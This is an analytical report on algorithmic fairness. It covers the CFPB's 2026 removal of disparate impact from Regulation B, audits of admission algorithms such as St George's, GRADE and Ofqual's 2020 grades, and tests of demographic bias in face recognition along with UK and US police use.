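The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other traits in 1976. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Federal Register on 22 April, deleted that test and added a statement that the Act does not recognise it. The change took effect on 21 July.

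The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, and in 2015 it explained that a law allows such claims only if it refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people who take them. The Act only forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed trait. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate impact claims.

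Opponents, including state attorneys general and members of Congress, replied that other laws with similar wording do allow such claims. They also cited a 1976 Senate report on the Act, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices and referred to the employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact. The CFPB accepts that the report is evidence of what Congress intended but gives the Act's text more weight.

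The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The CFPB fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will avoid useful innovations or will consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. An industry group argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people. Opponents said that disparate impact is an important tool for finding discrimination as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and answered the policy objections by saying that policy cannot override the law.

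The field studies give each side some support. On average, the online platform overcharged women for the loans it made in 2019, apparently without anyone intending it, so the incentive to price accurately was not enough. But Coots and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, giving the model each applicant's sex, which is the kind of response the CFPB objects to. It would be disparate treatment, which remains illegal, even though a lender that overcharges women by mistake does not break the credit law under the revised regulation.

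*CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) describes the new commentary as treating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a law about disparate treatment only. A lender that deliberately chose a feature as a proxy to exclude Black applicants would therefore still be liable. That intention is hard to prove when software selects the features because they predict repayment.

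The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in 2015, so the rule matters less for mortgages than for personal, car, student and business loans. States can also enforce their own laws. Courts have the final say on what a federal law means, so a borrower can still argue that the credit law covers disparate impact, though without the regulation's support.

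The same rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, so that the ban covers statements of an intention to discriminate but not those that merely create a negative impression. It barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which companies had set up to reach people who would otherwise struggle to borrow.

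Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit organisation and two consultancies sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and their written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027.

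The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. In a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) says that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Bhutta and colleagues' study of automated underwriting suggests that risks missing from the public data account for part of that gap. The legal dispute, however, is mainly about what Congress authorised. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that the losing side in Washington will appeal and that the question will eventually reach the Supreme Court.

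## Studies of real admission systems

Lenders find out whether their borrowers repaid, so researchers can check credit scores against repayment. Most publicly known admission models were trained on an institution's own past decisions, which don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have done well. Direct evidence on admissions is therefore scarcer than on credit. It comes from one official inquiry, what institutions have published about their own systems, and a few studies of real applicants' files.

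### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to take over the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, staff rejected three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen studied how the assessors graded applications and wrote rules to imitate them. He kept modifying the program until, in 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

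The program was a rule fitted to the past judgements of staff, which many later admission models also used as their target. It was not modern machine learning. Franglen seems to have set the points by hand, whereas a learning algorithm would find the weights by minimising a loss.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better, and the program added 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office in 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school, and seeing an administrator enter an application. He asked to see the score for the same person as a white man and then as a non-white woman. It rose from 19 to 37, a difference equal to the sum of the two penalties. The applicant would have been interviewed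 as a white man but not as a non-white woman.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The Commission found that the school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

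Sixty applicants are 3% of the total, and the program and the panel disagreed on 5–10% of applications anyway, so a test of overall agreement could hardly have distinguished this program from one without the penalties. Agreement with the panel also couldn't show that the program was fair, because the panel had the same prejudice. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias. They also note that 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing who applied, which is why the Commission wanted application forms to include a question about race.

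The proof was unusually clear because the rule existed as code. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can change one feature of an applicant and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can run this test on a selection panel. Collier ran it on the program in a few minutes, but only after the program had been in use for four years. A senior committee had reviewed the program beforehand and seen nothing wrong, and when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential.

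### GRADE at the University of Texas

GRADE, short for GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator, was a machine learning system that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used from 2013 to 2019 to organise applications for its PhD programme. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained a logistic regression on 1,467 applications from the previous four years, with the committee's decision as the label. The features included grades, test scores, research area, previous institutions and the words in recommendation letters. The model had no information about publications or awards.

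In 2013 GRADE gave each of 588 new applicants a score between 0 and 5, which determined how closely the committee had to look at the file:

| GRADE's score | Applications | What reviewers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Review the file in full |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A check took about a fifth as long as a full review and covered information the model did not have, such as publications. A reviewer who disagreed with the score had to review the file in full. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the whole process took 145 hours instead of 549.

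GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but a prediction that the committee would reject everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. This small advantage is hard to interpret because reviewers could see GRADE's scores and let a score stand if they agreed with it. Reviewers did not see the scores in 2012, so that year's decisions would have allowed a cleaner test, but the paper gives accuracy figures only for 2013.

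Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. It assigned them zero weight, and they concluded that the committee decided on academic merit. That inference is weak. The training procedure minimised

loss + λ Σ |*w*<sub>*j*</sub>|,

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight on feature *j* and λ sets the size of a penalty on weights. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the loss by less than the penalty costs. Zero therefore means that a feature added little to the others, some of which may be proxies for it. The model used only 58 of its 427 features, and grades from graduate school also got zero weight. Few people would conclude from this that the committee ignored graduate grades.

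One proxy was built into the model. For each institution, GRADE estimated the chance that the committee would admit one of its graduates, using roughly

(α + number admitted) / (α + β + number of applicants),

where α and β set the starting estimate. Suppose α is 1 and β is 9, so that an institution with no past applicants starts at 10%. If the committee has rejected all ten applicants from a women's college, the estimate falls to 1/20, or 5%, and the next applicant from there begins with a disadvantage whatever the reason for the earlier rejections. A second feature sorted institutions into "elite", "good" and "other" according to a survey of the department's own staff.

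Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed in December 2020 alleged that GRADE may have undervalued women's colleges and historically Black universities. The formula could have had this effect, but nobody has published GRADE's scores by group, so whether it did is unknown. Manish Raghavan, who researches bias in algorithms, was surprised that there seemed to have been no audit. Collier's test would not have detected the problem, because sex and ethnicity had no weight in the score and changing them would have left it the same.

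Risto Miikkulainen told The Register (*Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI*, 2020) that, as far as the developers could measure, GRADE "did not add biases". The critics' main complaint could still be right, because a system that accurately reproduces a biased committee's decisions discriminates without adding any bias of its own. The department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because of the potential to encode bias, while a university spokesperson said it was because the system had become too difficult to maintain.

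### England's 2020 exam grades

English universities make most of their offers conditional on A-levels, exams taken at about 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without them. It asked teachers to predict each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the regulator did not simply use the predictions because they would have raised the share of A-level grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, and because some schools had been more generous than others.

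Ofqual kept the rankings and replaced most of the predicted grades. For each school and subject, its model predicted the distribution of grades from the school's past results, with an adjustment if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Suppose a school had 20 students in a subject and the model predicted 10% As, 40% Bs and 50% Cs. The top two students in the ranking would get As, the next eight Bs and the rest Cs. The third student would get a B even if they were as good as the first two, and might have got an A at a school with better past results.

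Past results predict grades poorly in very small classes, so the model gave more weight to teachers' generous predictions where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject. Private schools have more such classes. The share of their A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. This is good evidence of unequal treatment by type of school, although type of school is not a protected trait.

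The more common allegation was that the algorithm penalised poorer students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives results for three equal groups of students, based on an index of child poverty where they lived. The gaps between the richest and poorest groups, in percentage points, were:

| Share of grades | 2019 exams | Teachers' predictions, 2020 | Algorithm, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
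| C or above | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The algorithm did not widen either gap compared with 2019. But it lowered the poorest group's share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points from the teachers' predictions, and the richest group's by 8.3. Ofqual cites research showing that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than other students'. If so, the larger cut corrected a larger error. Someone who thinks that ordinary exams understate what poorer students can do would say the cut restored an old disadvantage. It is impossible to tell from these figures which view is right, because nobody sat the exams.

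Some individuals also had large changes that the averages didn't show. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) reports that 10% of candidates got calculated grades three or more grades below their teachers' grades. The three grades must be a total across a candidate's subjects, since 96.4% of individual grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Ofqual found no group of students that was systematically and substantially more likely to have such a gap.

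Within days of the A-level results, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and gave students their teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records that its chair apologised. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods and also withdrew them. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that attainment gaps had not widened in any of the four countries, but that the perception of unfairness to poorer students was a key cause of public anger. It also criticised the lack of human checks on individual results. Ofqual had tested for fairness between groups, but many complaints were about fairness to individuals. Two equally able students could get different grades because earlier students at their schools had got different grades.

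### Removing race from a ranking model

On 29 June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering applicants' race. The ruling rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also binds private colleges that take federal money. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if they connect it to a quality of character or an ability that the applicant would bring. They may not use essays to recreate the old system indirectly. The Court did not decide whether military academies may consider race.

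Researchers at a highly selective US university used its own applications to test the effect of removing race from a ranking model. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), summarising this work in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, report that removing race made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. The arbitrariness comes from model multiplicity. The original paper, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), found that under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, compared with the 20% expected from a perfectly stable ranking.

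A model that ignores race does not necessarily select students with stronger academic records when it is trained to predict past admission decisions, because the committee cared about much more than grades. Applicants on either side of the cut-off at such a selective university probably also have similar academic records. The result concerns the model's ranking, not the class that admissions officers would have admitted after reading the files.

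Deleting the race column also leaves the labels unchanged. Decisions made before 2023 reflect policies that considered race, so a model trained on them without the race column may reward proxies for race that earlier committees did not value for their own sake. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a college could lawfully use such a model. Training only on later decisions would avoid the question but discard several years of data.

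### Whether admissions officers follow the score

Colleges that use models usually say that people make the final decision. Steve Rolston, a physicist at the University of Maryland, doubted that this was much protection in GRADE's case. He said that being told an algorithm has rated someone low "will inevitably bias the way you look at it". Lee and colleagues tested a related concern in a field experiment on 19,545 real applications to the selective university in its 2022 admissions cycle.

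Researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but when each sorted the applicants into ten bands, 73% of applicants were in different bands under the two models. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's band the admissions officers would see. If the officers followed the bands, an applicant would have had a better chance of admission when the officers saw the more favourable one.

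| Applicants on whom the models disagreed | Share admitted |
|---|---|
| Officers saw the less favourable score | 4.0% |
| Officers saw the more favourable score | 4.4% |

The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). It did not grow steadily as the models' disagreement grew, and the results were similar for first-generation students and underrepresented minorities. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which model they saw.

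That conclusion is slightly too reassuring. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. When the admission rate is 4%, one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether officers gave the scores little weight or relied on them but disregarded small differences. Every application came with a score, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without one.

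The university also used its scores more cautiously than Texas had. They helped officers decide which files to read first, but no score excluded anyone or reduced the review a file received. At Texas, a low GRADE score usually meant that a reviewer only checked the file instead of reading it in full, so an applicant could miss a full reading even if reviewers were good at resisting the score's influence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that use scores to reduce review.

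More colleges are using AI in admissions. Lee and colleagues cite an industry survey in which about half of US admissions offices used AI tools in 2023. In 2025, Virginia Tech announced that it would combine human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system, though staff still make the final decisions.

### Past admission or later grades

Both GRADE and the selective university's models predict past admission decisions. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for choosing that label instead of students' later grades. Grades were not yet available for recent applicants, and a college that wants a varied class looks for more than high marks. Using past decisions as the label introduces label bias, as it did at St George's.

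Students' later grades give a college some independent evidence about its judgement of applicants. But a model trained on those grades can overrate applicants from a group that the admissions committee held to a higher standard, a reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. Grades also depend on which courses students take and how well the college supports them.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), which Kleinberg and colleagues cite in a later paper, compared race-blind and race-aware models that predicted how well Black and White students would do at college. The data came from NELS:88, a national survey that followed Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988. For any given share of Black students among those selected, the race-aware model chose a group with better college grades.

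The gain came largely from ranking Black students more accurately against one another. An invented example shows how a blind model can get this wrong. Suppose that the best prediction of college performance is 0.8 × test score + 0.2 × school grades in group A, but 0.2 × test score + 0.8 × school grades in group B. If 80% of students belong to A and the features are distributed alike in both groups, a blind model will use weights of 0.68 and 0.32. Now take two students from group B:

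| Student in group B | Test score | School grades | Blind prediction | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 50 | 63.6 | 54 |
| Second | 50 | 70 | 56.4 | 66 |

The blind model ranks the wrong student higher, and lowering its threshold for group B would admit more of the group without correcting that order. The NELS:88 comparison is good evidence that knowing a student's race can help in interpreting their record, but it covers only people who went to college, and their records date from the early 1990s. Since 2023, a US college that ranked applicants with a race-aware model would almost certainly be breaking the law, even if the model made better predictions for Black applicants.

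A model that predicts real outcomes can still make unequal errors. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used national survey data on about 15,000 students to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree:

| Error | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a degree, but the model predicted failure | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Did not complete a degree, but the model predicted success | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

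Both kinds of error favour White and Asian students. Accurate scores would produce the same pattern through infra-marginality if White and Asian students were more likely to graduate, so the table doesn't prove that the model misjudged anyone's chances. But if a college admitted students on such predictions, it would reject a larger share of the Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated than of the White and Asian students who would have.

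Colleges already use similar predictions for students they have admitted. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that Texas A&M stopped using race to calculate how likely its students were to struggle. The investigation had found racial disparities in the risk scores, but this does not show that the scores were less accurate for some races than for others. Experts feared that advisers would steer Black students away from science, mathematics and engineering. Iris Palmer of New America, a think tank, doubted that removing race would solve the problem, because ZIP code, high school and family income can together act as a proxy for race. The harm from an error depends heavily on whether a college responds to a high risk score by offering the student more tutoring or by suggesting an easier subject.

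## Tests of face recognition products and records of police use

Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, unlike whether a college should have admitted an applicant it turned away, which nobody can check. Testers with enough photographs of known people can therefore measure a face recognition product's errors without seeing its code or training data. Records of police use are much patchier than test results, and they are harder to interpret because a false match does little harm until an officer or a shop worker acts on it.

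### Guessing sex, checking identity and searching a database

Public concern about biased face recognition owes a lot to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman but doesn't identify the person. Buolamwini and Gebru collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Depending on the product, the software was wrong about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the same companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%.

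The US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran a much larger study of face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that many people have cited tests of sex classifiers as evidence about recognition. A sex classifier assigns a single photograph to one of two built-in categories, while a recognition network compares two photographs and has no categories. A company's software could be bad at guessing the sex of dark-skinned women and good at telling them apart, or the reverse. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that large companies sold face software that worked badly for some groups, but it does not estimate how often a police search picks the wrong person.

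The harm from a recognition error also depends on how the system is used. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, a missed match is usually fixed by a second attempt, while a false match lets an impostor in. In a one-to-many search, a false match can link an uninvolved person to a crime. A missed match may let a guilty person go free, which harms the public rather than that person.

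### How false matches multiply in a search

Suppose a system wrongly matches a fraction *f* of pairs of strangers, and police search a database of *N* people for somebody who isn't in it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the search returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This is the false positive rate of a search. The table gives it for two groups, assuming that each person's photograph is compared only with others from the same group:

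| People in the database | Group A: *f* is 1 in a million | Group B: *f* is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

An error rate that would be excellent for a door lock is far too high for searching a database of a million people. To keep the false positive rate at 1% per search, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million comparisons.

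The ratio between the groups falls from 10 to about 1.6 as the database grows, because almost every search of a large enough database returns somebody. The largest search, of a million people, is still no fairer, because it returns on average one wrong person in group A and ten in group B.

Search software can depart from this formula because some programs don't compare the photograph with every entry. NIST therefore measures search errors separately instead of calculating them from one-to-one results.

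Police investigators often use no threshold. They ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a person looks through them. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive rate is then 100% for everybody, because a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns 50 faces. That rate can't differ between groups, so the reviewer's ability to reject lookalikes matters instead. Grother and colleagues cite research finding that people vary widely in this skill, and that their accuracy depends partly on how their own race and sex relate to those of the faces they are judging.

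### NIST's 2019 report

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the arrest photographs were labeled by race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead, and limited the comparison to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

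They applied one threshold to everyone, as Linghu and colleagues did later. Differences in false matches were the larger problem. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

On the good-quality immigration photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On US arrest photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men with nearly every algorithm, though this gap was smaller than the gap between racial groups. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

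The results for East Asian faces depended on where the developer was. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on these faces, the opposite of the general pattern, so the faces can't be inherently harder to tell apart by enough to explain the usual gap. Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, which would fit the experiments on training mix, but Grother and colleagues tested the finished algorithms and not their training data.

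The size of the gap also varied. More accurate algorithms can be expected to have smaller gaps, and Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives for some of the very accurate search algorithms. A general claim that face recognition is or isn't biased is therefore little help in judging the product a particular police force has bought.

### NIST's current tests

NIST still tests new algorithms as companies submit them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides last updated that December, describes the search test. The database holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 better photographs, taken in offices where people apply for documents. Only some of these people have a picture in the database, so the test measures both missed matches and false ones. NIST compares eight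 groups, formed from two sexes and four regions of birth.

One algorithm on the slides had a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women, and about 19 times higher for West African women, than for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Both algorithms were tested on the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't have caused the larger gap.

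The ratio of 200 partly reflects who is in the database. A person can only be confused with people who are there, and the false matches are mostly with people of the same sex and origin. Dividing each group's rate by its number of people in the database gives a rough idea of how easily the algorithm confuses any two of them:

| Women born in | People in the database | False positive rate, relative to Eastern Europe | The same, per person in the database |
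|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 200 | About 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 19 | About 50 |

On this calculation, the algorithm is nearly as bad at telling West African women apart from one another as it is with East Asian women. The calculation is crude, since it ignores false matches between regions and assumes that errors grow in proportion to the size of the database. But it explains why NIST warns against applying these search results to other databases. If a police force holds arrest photographs of a large share of one ethnic group, members of that group face more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for all groups. If the software is also worse at telling them apart, the two effects multiply.

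NIST's one-to-one test divides people more finely, into 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and both sexes), and sets the threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produce a false match overall. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the best system in March 2025 falsely matched women over 65 from West Africa at 358 times the rate for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. CaraComp takes this figure from the Federation of American Scientists. The figure compares two extremes, which will be further apart with 50 groups than with eight.

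NIST therefore also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. Suppose three groups have one false match per million comparisons and a fourth has 100. The geometric mean is 3.2, so the measure is 32. If one group has a rate of 1 and the other three have 100, the measure is only 3.2, although the ratio of highest to lowest is still 100. The measure is thus higher when the system works exceptionally badly for one group than when it works exceptionally well for one.

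### Image quality and training data

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives different explanations for the two kinds of error. Missed matches depend strongly on the photograph. Causes include poor exposure and cameras at a fixed height, which photograph very tall or short people at an angle. The 2019 results support this. African American and White people had the lowest rates of missed matches on arrest photographs, which police take with standardised equipment. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates on border photographs, which were of poorer quality.

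False matches occur even with excellent photographs. NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, but also says that a group's under-representation in the training data can raise its false match rate. Both can be true, because a network trained on few faces from a group may not have learned to measure the differences between those faces.

Tests of finished products can't show how much of the gap comes from training data, because vendors usually keep their training sets secret. Vendors may also differ in their networks, their loss functions and the quality of their pictures. If one product has a ratio of 200 and another a ratio of 3, the second vendor may have collected more East Asian faces, or may have trained on the same mix by a better method. A police force can choose between the products without knowing the reason for the difference, but a regulator deciding whether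 to require balanced training sets needs to know it. The regulator would learn more from experiments that change only the training data.

Adjusting the threshold can't easily replace better training. Equalized odds would generally require a separate threshold for each group, but NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. Raising the common threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases missed matches.

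### The test of the UK police database

British police have had to decide how to make that trade-off. They can search about 19 million custody photographs using stills from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm, which comes from Cognitec. At the setting police used, searches returned the right person more than 99% of the time when that person was in the test database.

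For people who were not in the database, the results were very unequal. The news site DIGIT reports false positive rates of 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, which NPL found at the lower of two thresholds. NPL also found a large difference by sex:

| Person searched for, who is not in the database | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
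| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Most of the gap between Black and White people therefore came from searches for women. Reporting results only by race would have overstated the risk to Black men and understated it for Black women.

The 99% hit rate does not prevent these errors. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, half of whom are in the database, and the test rates apply. About 495 searches return the right person and about 50 return only wrong ones, so 9% of the searches that return anyone return only innocent people. For White people, the figure would be 0.04%.

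The *Summary* gives no error rates by group and says only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. It places this problem at the operational setting, and the dispute is about how that setting was chosen. In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but it had also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

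Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The higher threshold would have let many offenders go unidentified if most were correct, but would have spared officers work and innocent people suspicion if most were wrong. The training data may have created the disparity, but police knew about it when they went back to the lower threshold, and that decision determined how many people it affected.

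According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers, Home Office ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The government did not publish the report until 4 December 2025. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

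The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national face matching service. NPL tested this algorithm too, and the *Summary* reports that police can use it at settings with "no significant demographic variation". That is a large improvement if it holds in practice, but the error rates may still differ, because a test may be too small to detect a real difference when errors are rare. Police might also choose other settings. The government planned a trial in early 2026. Inspectors still reported bias in the police algorithm in November 2026, which suggests that the new one had not yet replaced it when they inspected.

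### How officers use the results

The official safeguard is human review. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the original image, an investigator compares them again, and both should seek other evidence before anyone acts. The *Summary* says that these checks protect the public from the algorithm's bias. At the government's request, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined whether police carry out the checks.

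The inspectorate had earlier told forces to "fully exploit" searches of stored images and not to close an investigation without one, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match, but these figures don't measure how often the match was right.

Its November 2026 report found serious gaps in the checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. In a few cases, relying on the software led to "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several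 faces, so NPL's results may not reflect the software's accuracy in ordinary use.

Ministers had asked the inspectors to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, but poor records make this hard to answer. CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which makes it more likely that the software will pick somebody who should no longer be in the database.

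NIST warns that a face recognition product's similarity score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person, and the same score can mean different things in two vendors' products or in two versions of one product. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treat a match as evidence instead of a probability score, but a match gives officers even less information than a probability would.

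On 4 November 2026, shortly before the inspectors' report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. The inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs this use.

### Live scanning and who gets scanned

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

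The error rate of a live system depends greatly on whether errors are divided by faces scanned or by alerts. Bot Mutiny reports that a five-month trial by Western Australia Police scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, or about one error for every 153,000 faces. If each arrest followed one correct alert and there were no other alerts, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or 7%. The rate per face measures the risk to someone walking past the camera, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the way police calculated their error rate.

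Police use of face recognition can harm one group more than another if officers check that group more often, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people South Wales Police officers chose to check with face recognition in 2025, but about 7% of the population. If nobody was checked twice, a minority resident was about four times as likely to be checked as a White one. With equal false match rates, minority residents would have about four times as many false matches per person. The comparison can't show whether officers chose people unfairly, because the people officers meet in an area may differ from its residents.

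### Wrongful arrests

In the United States, lawsuits and press investigations have documented individual cases in detail. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. Most of them were Black. In each of three well-known cases, the software returned the wrong person, and police could have discovered the mistake before the arrest:

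| Person arrested | Alleged crime | What police could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Stealing watches from a shop | Where he was at the time of the theft |
| Randal Reid, Georgia, 2022 | Using stolen card details in Louisiana | Whether he had ever been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Carjacking | Whether the suspect was heavily pregnant, as she was |

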